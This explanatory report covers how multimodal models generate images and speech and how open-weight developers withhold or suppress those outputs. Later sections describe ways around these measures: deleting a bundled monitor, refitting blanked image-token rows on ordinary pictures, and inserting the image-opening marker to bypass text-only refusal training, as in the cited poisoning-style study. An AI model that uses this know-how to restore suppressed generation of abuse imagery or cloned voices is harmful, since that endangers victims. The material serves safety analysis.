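# Separable architecture and the withholding of image and speech output from open-weight models

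## How multimodal models produce images and speech, and why developers hold those outputs back

A multimodal model is an AI model that handles more than one kind of data, usually text together with images, sound or video. Many of these models accept images and recordings as input but produce only text, while others can also generate images or speech. Some developers publish their models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters (the billions of numbers that determine what the model does), run them and retrain them. Because developers cannot recall the weights after publishing them, some have wanted to release a model's ability to generate text without its ability to generate images or speech.

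How easily developers can withhold image output depends on how the model is built. If a separate component generates the images, the developer can leave it out of the download. If the same parameters produce both text and images, the developer can only try to disable image generation in weights that other people may retrain.

### From a typed request to a picture

When someone types "draw a red cube", software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The tokens go into the backbone, the large transformer that does most of the model's processing. A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. At each position in the sequence, the backbone computes a long list of numbers called its internal state. The state at the last position determines what comes next.

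To produce text, the model uses its output head, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the internal state h by row w_k gives token k a score, s_k = w_k · h. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j). The model samples a token from those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process for the next token.

A picture needs an extra stage, because a later component has to turn the backbone's output into pixels. One common approach uses image tokens, which are whole-number codes that each stand for a patch of an image. An image tokenizer has an encoder that turns pictures into these codes and a decoder, or detokenizer, that turns the codes back into pictures. The tokenizer usually keeps a learned list of vectors, called the codebook. The encoder converts each patch to a vector and records the number of the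 nearest codebook entry. Once the developer has added these codes to the vocabulary, the output head has a row for each of them, and the backbone can predict an image code the same way it predicts a word. With a grid of 32 by 32 patches, the picture of the red cube takes 1,024 predictions, which the decoder then turns into pixels.

The backbone can instead pass features, meaning its internal states or numbers computed from them, to a separate diffusion model. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until a picture is left, and the features steer this process towards a red cube. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) describes connecting the two models either through special query tokens, whose states the diffusion model takes in, or through an intermediate compressed representation of the image that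 the backbone predicts. The appeal of this approach is better picture quality. Rounding every patch to the nearest entry in a finite codebook loses detail, and the paper attributes the limited image quality of earlier token-based models to this rounding.

Some recent designs use codes and diffusion together. In *MANZANO* (2025), the backbone predicts image tokens that carry the meaning of the picture, and a diffusion decoder fills in the fine detail. The developers could scale the two separately, and enlarged the backbone to 30 billion parameters and the decoder to 3 billion. UniAR, the model in *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026), separates the two roles further. Its diffusion decoder has 2.5 billion parameters and receives no text. The backbone sets the colour, shape and layout in the tokens, and the decoder renders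 them. The decoder of X-Omni, a rival model, has 12 billion parameters and receives the text prompt as well as the visual features. A developer who removes UniAR's decoder from a release therefore removes the rendering but leaves the ability to compose a picture in the published backbone.

The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) finds that models that both interpret and generate images generally have an encoder for each kind of input, a backbone in the middle and a decoder for each kind of output. They differ in how much of the image generation the backbone does, and *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) groups them roughly by this difference. In models such as Meta's Chameleon, one transformer predicts both text and image tokens. In Transfusion and BAGEL, one transformer handles both text and images but produces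 the image by diffusion. In OmniGen2 and Qwen-Image, a separate diffusion network generates the image using the language model's internal states.

Chameleon is a shared-token model (also called early-fusion or token-based), in which one transformer reads and predicts text and image tokens from one vocabulary. Such a model still needs a decoder to turn image tokens into pixels, but the same weights generate both its text and its image tokens. The two abilities also affect each other during training. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that the choice of image tokenizer can change how well such a model handles text.

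### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Speech generation works similarly, for example in the Qwen-Omni models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Suppose the user now asks aloud what colour the cube is. An audio encoder turns the recording into features that the backbone, which Alibaba calls the Thinker, can process alongside text. The Thinker generates the answer, "The cube is red", as ordinary text tokens. A second transformer, the Talker, turns that answer into codes for sound.

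*Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) explains why the Talker needs both the Thinker's internal states and the exact tokens the Thinker chose. The internal states carry context that helps the speech sound natural, but they group words by meaning, not sound. The states for "sofa" and "couch" may be nearly identical, although the words sound nothing alike, so the Talker needs the tokens to produce the right word.

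*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the next version, in which the Talker also has access to the earlier conversation, so that rhythm, loudness and emotion can suit what came before. It represents each short slice of sound with several codes. The first is a rough approximation, and each later code corrects part of the remaining error, a scheme known as residual vector quantisation. The Talker's main network predicts the first code and an additional module predicts the others. A small convolutional network called Code2Wav then serves as the vocoder, the component that turns the codes into a waveform. Code2Wav uses only earlier sound, so it does not have to wait for the end of the sentence. Alibaba's team found that it produced better audio than heavier diffusion-based vocoders and needed less computing.

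The Thinker does not need the Talker to produce text. Information flows from Thinker to Talker to vocoder, so a developer could delete the Talker and the vocoder and still have a model that takes in audio and outputs text. Alibaba has kept this split in its newer model. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a Thinker that can take in ten hours of audio, with a Talker attached for speech.

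The Talker, Code2Wav and the diffusion decoders of Manzano and UniAR are all output parts, meaning that a model needs them only to produce a given kind of output.

### Why publish a model that only writes

A model that accepts pictures and sound but returns only text can already transcribe a meeting, describe a photograph to a blind person or pull the figures out of a scanned invoice. Developers who stop there are mostly worried about sexual images of real people and of children, impersonation, and fraud with cloned voices. Several of these harms require both input and output abilities. When OpenAI (2025) moved image generation from DALL·E, a diffusion model, into GPT-4o, the model that also wrote ChatGPT's text, one of the new risks it listed was that a user could supply a photograph and get back an altered version, which is impossible with a model that can only describe the photograph in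 words.

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, identified 6,310 AI-generated images of this kind in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Better detection may account for part of the rise, and the totals do not show how many of the images came from open-weight models.

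Reported losses from voice fraud are small relative to the attention it gets. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*, which summarises the FBI's annual report on internet crime, puts reported losses from "distress scams" at a little over $5 million. In these scams, a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in an emergency. Romance and confidence scams that used AI cost victims $19 million. For these, the article describes criminals using chatbots to write profiles and conversation scripts, which a text-only model can also do. Leaving speech out of a release therefore removes one tool for fraud but still leaves criminals able to generate text.

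### Checks that only a host can impose

A company that runs an image model on its own servers can instead manage these risks by offering image generation and policing its use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes such safeguards. Before a request reaches the image model, a language model checks it against OpenAI's policies and can refuse it. A separate model trained for safety review then checks the text and any images the user supplied. It also checks the generated image and blocks it if it breaks the rules. OpenAI adds provenance metadata and an invisible watermark to images. For biological risks, it reviews conversations afterwards and sometimes suspends accounts.

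OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts it had written to elicit forbidden images. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts produced a harmless image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden image that the user would have seen. For a sister model, Flare, the last figure was 1.41%. OpenAI warns that the automatic labels behind these rates may contain errors. Because the prompts were deliberately hostile, the rates don't indicate how often ordinary use produces forbidden images. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the November announcement of the next version, puts the volume of that use at 4 billion images a week.

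The results for sexual content show more clearly what the checks contribute. The safeguards blocked 89.1% of those prompts, 10.4% ended in a harmless picture from Sunburst, and 0.52% produced a forbidden one. Some of the blocked requests never reached the image model, so nobody can tell from these numbers how many forbidden pictures it would have drawn without the safeguards. Still, the low final rate for this category depends heavily on the software around the model.

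People who run downloaded weights can bypass all of that software, because they decide which programs run before and after the model on their own computers. If a developer included the monitor in the same package, a user could delete the line of code that calls it. There is also no account to suspend. One of OpenAI's measures, filtering explicit material out of the training data, does affect the weights themselves. Developers who publish weights can do the same, but a downloader can retrain the model on whatever they left out.

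### Withholding and suppressing

The developer of an open-weight model cannot rely on a host's checks, but can hold an ability back by withholding or suppressing it. Withholding means leaving parameters out of the published files, for example by releasing the Thinker but not the Talker and Code2Wav. Suppressing means changing the parameters before publishing them, or changing the code around them, so that the ability does not show.

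A developer can stop a shared-token model from producing images by changing the published code so that every image token gets a probability of zero. The model then answers every request in words, but any user who can edit the code can reverse the change. The developer can also train the model further until it stops producing image tokens. This is harder to undo, but users have every parameter and are free to train the model back. If the developer instead withholds part of the model, users can't recover the missing parameters by editing the remaining files, so they have to find or build a substitute. A single release can combine withholding with further training, for example by leaving out the image decoder and also training the backbone not to emit image tokens.

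Withholding an ability works only if three conditions hold. The ability must be contained in an identifiable set of parameters that the developer can remove. The rest of the model must still read, listen and write about as well without them. And the removed parameters must be expensive to replace. An ability is separable if it meets the first two conditions, regardless of how expensive it is to replace.

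A part of a model is separable only if a developer can delete it without much harm to the model's other abilities. Many models have one encoder for interpreting images and another for generating them, and a developer can drop the second with little effect on the model's ability to interpret images. Manzano uses a single encoder for both purposes. Deleting it would be just as easy, but the model could no longer take in images. A developer can remove Manzano's diffusion decoder, however, because it only renders images.

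Rebuild cost is the data, computing and skill that an outsider needs to replace a withheld part or restore a suppressed ability. Size is an unreliable guide to it. A decoder of 2.5 billion parameters should take less computing to train than one of 12 billion, but an outsider can replace even a large decoder with almost no work if someone else has already published a compatible one. The developer can therefore check two of the conditions before release, because they are facts about the model, but the third depends on what other people have published and can fail years later.

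## Decoders, vocoders and diffusion heads that can be left out of a release

The main output parts in published multimodal models are image decoders, vocoders, networks that generate speech codes, and diffusion heads. A developer can delete any of them and still have a model that writes text, because the backbone's text never passes through them. Withholding a part may remove most of an ability or only its last step. A vocoder only converts the codes it receives into sound, while a diffusion head can be a complete image generator that already worked before anyone attached it to a language model.

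### Image decoders

An image decoder turns image tokens, such as the 1,024 for the red cube, into pixels. It looks up each token's vector in the codebook, arranges the vectors in a grid, and passes the grid through a network that enlarges it in stages to the full picture.

The tokens describe the picture very compactly. If the codebook has 8,192 entries, each token carries 13 bits, because 2^13 = 8,192, and the 1,024 tokens take up 13,312 bits, or 1,664 bytes. An uncompressed colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes up 786,432 bytes. The decoder fills in the missing detail using what it learned in training about how edges, surfaces and shadows usually look. It may get the grain of the cube's surface wrong, but it won't draw a different object, because the tokens from the backbone already specify a cube.

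Developers usually train a plain image decoder together with its encoder to compress and reproduce pictures, before the backbone learns to write image tokens. Such a decoder never receives a prompt, and it has no information that would let it treat a forged photograph differently from a medical diagram.

Diffusion decoders can have billions of parameters, as Manzano's and UniAR's do, even though the backbone still determines what the picture contains. X-Omni's decoder also receives the text prompt, so it can take some of the picture's content directly from the prompt. When it does, it performs part of a diffusion head's function, so the difference between decoders and diffusion heads is one of degree.

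A model released without its image decoder can still write text, and it can interpret pictures if the developer publishes the encoder. Unless the developer has taken other steps to prevent it, the model can also generate image tokens. A user who asks for the red cube then gets a list of 1,024 whole numbers that no image viewer can open, but that a compatible decoder would turn into a picture of the cube.

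### Vocoders

Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni is a convenient example for speech because *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* gives the size of every part. The Thinker and the Talker are mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the table shows both the total and the number in use.

| Part | What it does | Parameters | Does a text answer need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder | Turns recordings into features | 650 million | Only if the input includes sound |
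| Vision encoder | Turns images and video into features | 540 million | Only if the input includes images or video |
| Thinker | Writes the answer as text | 30 billion (3 billion in use) | Yes |
| Talker | Writes the first code for each slice of speech | 3 billion (0.3 billion in use) | No |
| Residual-code module | Writes the remaining codes for each slice | 80 million | No |
| Code2Wav | Turns codes into a waveform | 200 million | No |

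The last three rows total about 3.3 billion parameters, a little under a tenth of the whole model. The vocoder, Code2Wav, accounts for about 0.6% of the model.

Code2Wav, the vocoder, turns the codes for each 80-millisecond slice of speech into sound. If the spoken answer "The cube is red" lasts 1.2 seconds, Code2Wav handles 15 slices. It does little of the computing. By the team's theoretical estimates for a single user, the Thinker needs about 13 milliseconds to write a token, the Talker 7, the residual-code module 14 and Code2Wav 3. These add up to about 37 milliseconds for each 80 milliseconds of speech, so the model can generate speech faster than it plays.

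Code2Wav receives only codes, not the text of the answer or the earlier conversation, so it processes harmful and harmless speech the same way. It can also be trained without the Thinker. The codes are a compressed form of sound, so a developer can train a vocoder by compressing recordings and scoring how well the network restores them.

If Alibaba had withheld only Code2Wav, the published model would still have generated text and speech codes that carried the words, pauses and tone of voice, but users couldn't have played the codes as audio. Similarly, when the image decoder is withheld, the published files include the part of the model that composes the image but not the part that renders it.

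### The network that writes speech codes

The Thinker produces the words, and the Talker determines how they sound. The sound matters a good deal for some harms, such as distress scams, which depend on a frightened voice at least as much as on the script.

Alibaba changed the connection between the two networks in Qwen3-Omni. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker received the Thinker's internal states for the text it wrote. In Qwen3-Omni, the Talker receives the text itself and takes features from the Thinker only for sound and images. According to the technical report, text tokens and their vectors carry practically the same information, so passing on the internal states gains little, while the features for sound and images do add something. The team's example is speech translation, where the output should keep the original speaker's rhythm and timbre, which the translated text doesn't contain.

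As a side effect, the Thinker now passes its message to the Talker as ordinary text. The team points out that other software can process this text first, for instance a safety filter that checks the Thinker's answer before the Talker speaks it. The two networks can also follow separate instructions, one about what to write and the other about how to speak. A developer can therefore easily publish the Thinker without the Talker. Any text-to-speech program can read the Thinker's text aloud, though without the link to the speaker's own voice that the features provided.

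The team describes the system as a single model that can be trained end to end, so errors in the final speech could in principle be used to adjust the Thinker as well as the Talker. A developer can still separate the parts after joint training, because the Thinker receives nothing from the Talker when the model runs. If joint training did shape the Thinker, the published Thinker would keep the effects and still write text on its own.

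Qwen3-Omni handles text in 119 languages, understands speech in 19 and speaks 10. Removing the Talker and the components after it would eliminate speech output, but the model would still handle text and understand speech in the same number of languages.

Alibaba published three versions of the model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The standard version produces speech. The Thinking version reasons over text, sound, images and video before it answers. The Captioner, which Alibaba made by training the standard version further, writes detailed descriptions of sound recordings. The Thinking and Captioner versions output text, and Alibaba appears to have published both with only the Thinker component. This has an obvious practical motive, since anyone who wanted captions would otherwise download more than 3 billion parameters that never run. The absence of speech output from a release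 is therefore poor evidence of a safety decision unless the developer describes it as one.

A developer concerned only about cloned voices can withhold just the encoder that captures a voice from a recording and publish the other speech parts.

### Diffusion heads

A diffusion head turns random noise into an image or a sound, guided by the backbone. The design in *Transfer between Modalities with MetaQueries* (Pan, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) shows especially clearly what such a head contributes, because the backbone never changed. It connects a trained vision-language model, which reads images and text and writes text, to a trained diffusion model, which generates images. The vision-language model is the backbone, and its parameters stayed frozen during training.

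The bridge begins with N learnable queries, which the software adds to the input after the user's prompt. Each query is a vector of the same length D as the backbone's internal states. The backbone processes the queries as though they were tokens, and each one can draw on the prompt and the queries before it. Their final states, called the conditions C, then pass through a connector, a 24-layer transformer that converts them into the form the diffusion model expects for its guidance. The diffusion model receives these converted conditions in place of the usual encoded text prompt.

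The queries are tiny compared with the connector. The smallest version of the system has 256 queries of 896 numbers each, about 229,000 numbers in all, and a connector with roughly 316 million parameters.

Training uses the diffusion model's ordinary objective. The software takes a picture from a collection of captioned images, adds a random amount t of noise ε to get a noisy version x_t, and asks the diffusion model to work out what noise it added. For a model that predicts the noise directly, as Stable Diffusion v1.5 does, the loss is

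L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, C)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's guess and E is the average over pictures, noise and noise levels. The caption goes into the backbone, and the backbone affects the loss only through C. A good C tells the diffusion model what the hidden picture shows, which makes the noise easier to guess. The training signal runs back through the diffusion model and the connector, and then through the frozen backbone to the queries. It updates everything on that path except the backbone.

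Pan and colleagues trained on 25 million publicly available image-caption pairs, making eight passes over the set. They then trained on pairs of related images from the web, with instructions that a vision-language model wrote to connect the two. This taught the system to edit an image or place a given subject in a new scene. The backbone stayed frozen here as well.

They built three sizes, on vision-language backbones of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and tried two diffusion models as the head: Stable Diffusion v1.5 and Sana, which has 1.6 billion parameters. In the smallest version with Sana, the parts used only to make images have about 1.9 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as the backbone. Qwen3-Omni's speech parts, by comparison, made up a tenth of the model, so a developer can't assume that the parts to be withheld will be a small share of the whole.

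Deleting the queries, the connector and the diffusion model leaves the original vision-language model, with its parameters unchanged because they were frozen during training. It reads photographs, charts and documents exactly as well as before, but it cannot generate or edit images. Freezing the backbone did not reduce image quality much, at least in the researchers' own comparisons with versions in which they trained it too.

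### How much of the content each part decides

Several experiments with MetaQueries help show how the backbone and the head divide the work. In one, Pan and colleagues replaced the learned queries with random ones. The pictures still looked good but matched their prompts far less well. FID, which measures visual quality by comparing the statistics of generated pictures with those of a reference set, rose modestly from 7.43 to 8.59 (lower is better). The score on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the objects, colours and positions that the prompt asked for, fell from 0.56 to 0.35, and the score on a benchmark of long, detailed prompts fell from 75.35 to 54.81. The diffusion model had learned to draw before it was attached to the backbone, and the queries mostly determined the content of the pictures.

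The backbone also contributes knowledge that the diffusion model may lack. When asked for the national flag of the country where Yellowstone National Park is located, the combined system drew the flag of the United States. The researchers credit the frozen backbone with working out the country.

The diffusion model can also be guided without the learned queries. When the researchers instead gave it the backbone's last-layer states for the words of the prompt, it did about as well on visual quality and GenEval as it did with 64 learned queries, and slightly better on long prompts. A vision-language model that has never had an image head therefore already produces internal states that can steer one. Withholding the queries and the connector would keep back very little, because the ability to draw is in the diffusion model.

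The four parts can be compared by how much their output varies when the input is fixed. A vocoder given the same speech codes produces nearly the same recording every time, and a plain image decoder behaves similarly with a fixed grid of tokens. The Talker's output can vary more, because the same sentence can sound calm or panicked. A diffusion head's output may vary the most, because guidance for "a woman at a desk" leaves open her face, her clothes, the room and the light, and each new sample of starting noise can give a different picture.

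The width of that range also depends on the guidance. Pan and colleagues found that adding queries steadily improved how well the system reconstructed a picture given to the backbone, so a head with rich enough guidance behaves more like a decoder. When the guidance is only a short description, most of the scene comes from the head itself.

A developer who trains a diffusion head can leave sexual images out of its training data, which will make the head worse at generating them. Filtering has less effect on a vocoder or a plain decoder, because these learn how small pieces of sound or image fit together, and skin, fabric and furniture appear in harmless pictures too. A decoder trained on filtered data would probably render a sexual image a little less cleanly, provided the backbone could compose it.

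Withholding a diffusion head like Sana removes the part of the model that can generate images, whereas withholding a plain image decoder removes only a conversion step that others may be able to supply. The Talker falls between these cases because it determines how a sentence is spoken, while the published Thinker still generates the words.

### Meta's three releases in 2026

Meta published two open-weight models in 2026 that take in images and return text, and it offers image generation through a third model in its own apps. The public record doesn't support the idea that Meta is holding image output back for safety, but it doesn't rule it out.

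The earliest hint about Meta's thinking came in April, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta planned eventually to offer versions of its new models under an open source licence. Before doing so, the company wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and to make sure that the models did not add new levels of safety risk. Axios listed these as separate aims and did not tie the proprietary pieces to safety. A company might keep a component to itself because competitors would copy it. The article does not identify the pieces or mention image output.

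Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) announced the launch of its image generator, Muse Image, on 7 July. Muse Image searches the web, writes and runs code to get plots and QR codes right, and revises its own drafts. It can share tools and plan tasks with Muse Spark, Meta's main language model. People use it through the Meta AI app, the company's website, Instagram Stories in the United States, and WhatsApp in some countries. Pictures made in the app and on the website carry an invisible watermark called Content Seal.

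Meta presents Muse Image as a separate product that works with Muse Spark, not as a decoder or diffusion head detached from it. Meta says that Muse Image uses compute on text tokens for reasoning and on visual tokens for drawing, but does not describe the network that produces either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the part that draws could be separated from the part that reasons. The announcement does not discuss open weights, so it gives no reason for withholding the weights.

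Muse Glimmer, the first of the open models, followed on 10 August. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes how Meta built the model. Meta distilled it from the larger Muse model, training it to imitate that model. It has 30 billion parameters, 2 billion in a vision encoder and 28 billion in a language model. The encoder cuts an image into patches, passes them through 50 layers, merges neighbouring patches in groups of four, and converts the result into vectors that the language model can process alongside words. It handles videos the same way, frame by frame, up to 96 frames per clip.

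Every connection in that description leads into the language model, which outputs text. NVIDIA, which hosts a copy, likewise lists the model's inputs as text and images and its output as text. Even when a user asks Muse Glimmer to find a bridge in a photograph, it returns the location as text. Meta shipped one optional part with the model, a small drafting network that guesses up to 15 tokens ahead to speed up the main model. Leaving it out reduces only speed.

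Muse Spark Open, which Meta released on 15 October, is far larger, with 816 billion parameters, and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls it natively multimodal and presents it as a model for coding and long autonomous tasks, but does not list its output types. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), from Meta's own PyTorch team, lists image, audio and text as inputs and describes the model's abilities with sound and pictures only as perception and understanding.

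Other evidence also suggests that the model outputs only text. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a repackaged copy of the weights, carries Hugging Face's label for models that take images and text and return text. The label omits the audio input that the PyTorch team describes, so it can't settle the question alone. *Life After Llama*, an article on the closed version of Muse Spark that Meta introduced in April, lists text, images and speech as inputs and text as the output. If that is right, the hosted model had no image output in the spring, and it is more likely that the whole Muse Spark line lacks image output than that Meta cut it from the open version released in October.

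Meta does give safety as a reason for a different decision. It says it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because open weights carry considerations of their own. The PyTorch team adds that this training is meant to make the model more robust against misuse when it runs alone, without the guardrails of a hosted system. In the terms used earlier, this is suppression of harmful behaviour within the published weights. The training concerns what the model will write and do, and Meta does not connect it with images.

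Meta also evaluated the model against its framework for the most severe risks and found that it met the thresholds for release. The framework addresses risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which covers an earlier closed version. Sexual images of real people and cloned voices are a different sort of harm, so meeting the thresholds is little evidence of how Meta weighs them. Meta has not said in these announcements why its two open models lack image output, whether for safety, for competition or simply because it built its image generator as a separate model.

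## Why a shared-token model leaves only suppression

In Chameleon, the shared-token model that Meta introduced in May 2024, the same parameters generate both images and text. A developer who wants to publish such a model without image generation can delete a few small components, but has to release the rest and suppress its ability to generate images.

### One vocabulary for words and patches

Chameleon's image tokenizer turns a 512 × 512 pixel image into 1,024 tokens, each one of 8,192 codes. *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (Chan, Corona et al., 2024) lists the same resolution and number of codes in its comparison of image tokens with human languages. According to Hugging Face's Chameleon documentation, text and image tokens share a vocabulary of 65,536 entries, so the image codes take up one-eighth of it.

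The backbone largely follows Llama 2, Meta's earlier text-only model. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) reports that Meta trained it from scratch on around 10 trillion tokens of mixed material. The smaller version has about 7 billion parameters in 32 layers, and its internal state at each position is a list of 4,096 numbers. After the softmax, the probability of token v is

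p(v | h) = exp(w_v · h) / Σ_u exp(w_u · h)

Here h is the internal state and w_v is the token's row in the output head, also 4,096 numbers long. The token's score, w_v · h, is the sum of the products of the matching entries of w_v and h. The exponential turns every score into a positive number, and the denominator sums over all 65,536 tokens u.

The formula treats the code for a patch of red paint the same way as the word "red". Which of the two comes next depends mostly on h, which the same 32 layers compute in both cases. To start drawing the red cube, the model predicts a marker that opens an image, and then the image codes.

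### What the developer can delete

The developer has to publish the image encoder if the model is to read pictures. In the code that vLLM, a program for running language models, uses for Chameleon, the encoder turns a picture into codes, and a lookup table converts each code into its number in the shared vocabulary. The backbone then fetches a vector for each number from the same input table that it uses for words. The developer therefore also has to publish the input table's rows for image tokens, as well as the codebook, which the encoder needs to find the codes.

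The image decoder can go, since the model never uses it to read, but the backbone would still generate image codes.

The developer can't withhold image output by removing layers from the backbone, because each layer applies the same parameters at every position, whether it holds a word or an image patch. Some of those parameters may matter more for generating images than for generating text, but the design doesn't separate them.

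That leaves the output head's rows for image tokens, which contain 8,192 × 4,096 = 33,554,432 numbers, or about 0.5% of a 7-billion-parameter model. Chameleon stores its output head separately from its input table. Some other models use one matrix for both, so deleting the image rows would also stop them from reading pictures.

Deleting the image-token rows barely affects the text. Let P_img(h) be the total probability the model assigns to image tokens in state h. After the deletion, the probability of each text token v becomes p(v | h) / (1 − P_img(h)). All text-token probabilities rise by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. In the middle of a sentence, P_img is close to zero, so the probabilities hardly change.

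A Swiss project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS has published models with these rows removed. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose vocabulary includes 131,072 image codes and 4,096 sound codes. The models read all of these codes, but the published output head has rows only for text. The team gives the practical reason that the models generate only text, and the scores for text tokens are the same without the extra rows.

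A developer who deletes rows is technically withholding them, but the rows are so easy to rebuild that the effect is much closer to suppression.

### Why blank rows are easy to refit

Suppose a developer overwrites the 8,192 image rows with zeros. An outsider can collect ordinary pictures and run them through the published encoder, which gives the correct sequence of codes for each. Feeding a sequence through the backbone produces an internal state h_t at each position t, and the code that really comes next, v_t, is the right answer for that position. Each picture supplies about 1,024 such examples, and nobody has to label anything. The outsider then adjusts the rows to minimise the usual training loss over all N positions:

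L = −(1/N) Σ_t log p(v_t | h_t)

Substituting the formula for p gives

L = (1/N) Σ_t [ log Σ_u exp(w_u · h_t) − w_{v_t} · h_t ]

If the outsider freezes the backbone, the states h_t are fixed and only the rows can change. The last term is then linear in the rows, and the first term, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, is convex. Their sum is also convex, so L has no poor local minima in which training could get stuck. Training can therefore approach the same lowest loss whatever numbers the developer left in the rows. Statisticians call this problem multinomial logistic regression.

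The slope of the loss shows what each training step does:

∂L/∂w_v = (1/N) Σ_t [ p(v | h_t) − 1(v_t = v) ] h_t

The term 1(v_t = v) equals 1 if v was the correct code at position t and 0 otherwise. Training moves against the slope, so it shifts the row for code v towards the states that v should follow and away from the states where v received too much probability.

Fitting the output rows is a convex problem, so it can find the best rows for a given set of hidden states, but picture quality also depends on whether those states contain enough information about the next patch. In Chameleon they should, because Meta trained the layers and the head together to predict image tokens. The layers learned to produce states from which a single matrix could pick out the next code, and blanking that matrix doesn't change the layers.

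Experiments support this. In *ANOLE* (2024), Chern, Su and colleagues restored image output to the published Chameleon by training only these rows, using 5,859 pictures and about 30 minutes on eight GPUs. *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models* (ICLR Blogposts) describes a further test in which researchers trained the head on four pictures of faces, and the model could then draw camels, dogs, valleys and wine glasses. The head can't have learned what a camel looks like from four faces, so the knowledge must have been in the model already.

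The test is weaker evidence about rows that a developer has wiped completely. Four pictures provide only 4,096 target tokens, so at least half of the 8,192 codes never appeared as a target. Chameleon's published image rows looked as if someone had added noise to them, but they weren't blank and may have kept some useful information. With blank rows, an outsider would probably need more than four pictures, though still a tiny number compared with the original training data.

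### Four forms of suppression

Developers can suppress image output at different depths, from the code around the model to the internal states of the backbone.

| Form | What the developer changes | How a downloader can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking tokens in software | The program that runs the model | Edit the program or use another one |
| Altering or deleting output rows | About 0.5% of the parameters, in Chameleon's case | Refit the rows on ordinary pictures |
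| Refusal training | How the model replies to requests for images | Insert the marker that opens an image, or retrain |
| Unlearning | The backbone's internal states | Retrain the backbone, at a cost that depends on how much is left |

Blocking requires no training. Hugging Face hosts a copy of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, that blocks Chameleon's 8,192 image tokens in a few lines of code. These lines set the tokens' scores to the lowest number the computer's number format can represent. The exponential of such a score is effectively zero, so the program never picks an image token.

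There are ordinary reasons to block image tokens. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that both interpret and generate images, found that one such model, Tar, occasionally produced image tokens during text-only tasks. Blocking those tokens prevents such errors but leaves the weights unchanged.

Refusal training changes the weights so that the model answers a request for a picture with a written refusal instead of the marker that opens an image. But the refusal depends entirely on whether the model produces that marker, a single token, and a person who runs the model can write it into the reply. The model then continues with image codes.

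### Whether safety training on text carries over to images

Most safety training uses text, and training a shared-token model to refuse in text may not change what it can draw. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's abilities with words and pictures can be separate even in a single backbone, so the model doesn't necessarily use one stored version of each concept for both.

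The researchers first asked ChatGPT-5 to reproduce nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe the same posters in words. Another AI model graded the pictures and descriptions against a checklist of details for each poster, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The pictures failed about 6% of the checks and the descriptions 45%. Some descriptions included characters who do not appear on the poster, an error that never occurred in the pictures.

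OpenAI has not published the architecture of GPT-5, so Aerni and colleagues ran controlled experiments on two open models. Janus-Pro, with 7 billion parameters, generates pictures as image tokens, while Harmon, with 1.5 billion, generates them as continuous features. The researchers trained only the language backbone and froze everything else, so anything the models learned had to be stored in the backbone.

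In one experiment, the models learned to draw 600 fictional people from their names. Each portrait had its own combination of eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessory. Given a name, the trained models drew most of these features correctly, but they barely beat random guessing (around 20%) on multiple-choice questions about the same features.

A second experiment used 840 images and made-up words for shapes, colours, patterns and positions. The models could also draw the fifth of combinations held out of training, so they had learned the individual concepts rather than just memorised pictures. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right position in about 97% of its pictures. But when asked which position a made-up word referred to, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

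For the safety test, Aerni and colleagues used one kind of photograph as a stand-in for forbidden content. They first trained Janus-Pro to produce it in response to an obscure phrase, like the code words some online forums use. They then trained the model, using only text, to refuse requests for the forbidden subject. This second stage used 110 prompts that asked for the subject in ordinary or deliberately misspelt words, and 110 harmless prompts that the model should answer with an image.

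Over three training runs, the models refused on average 89% of requests in ordinary words but only 24% of requests that used the obscure phrase, and they never refused a harmless request. Two of the three models never refused the phrase, so the third must have refused it about 70% of the time. When the researchers inserted the marker that opens an image, all the models could still draw the forbidden subject. Training a model to refuse in text can leave its ability to produce the images intact, and people can still reach that ability through wording the developer did not anticipate.

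The percentages don't predict how often a real safeguard would fail, because the researchers planted the link between the phrase and the subject, in a single model. The obscure phrase matters less to a developer who wants to block every picture, since the model wouldn't need to recognise the subject of the request. The marker is the bigger problem for that developer because it works for any subject.

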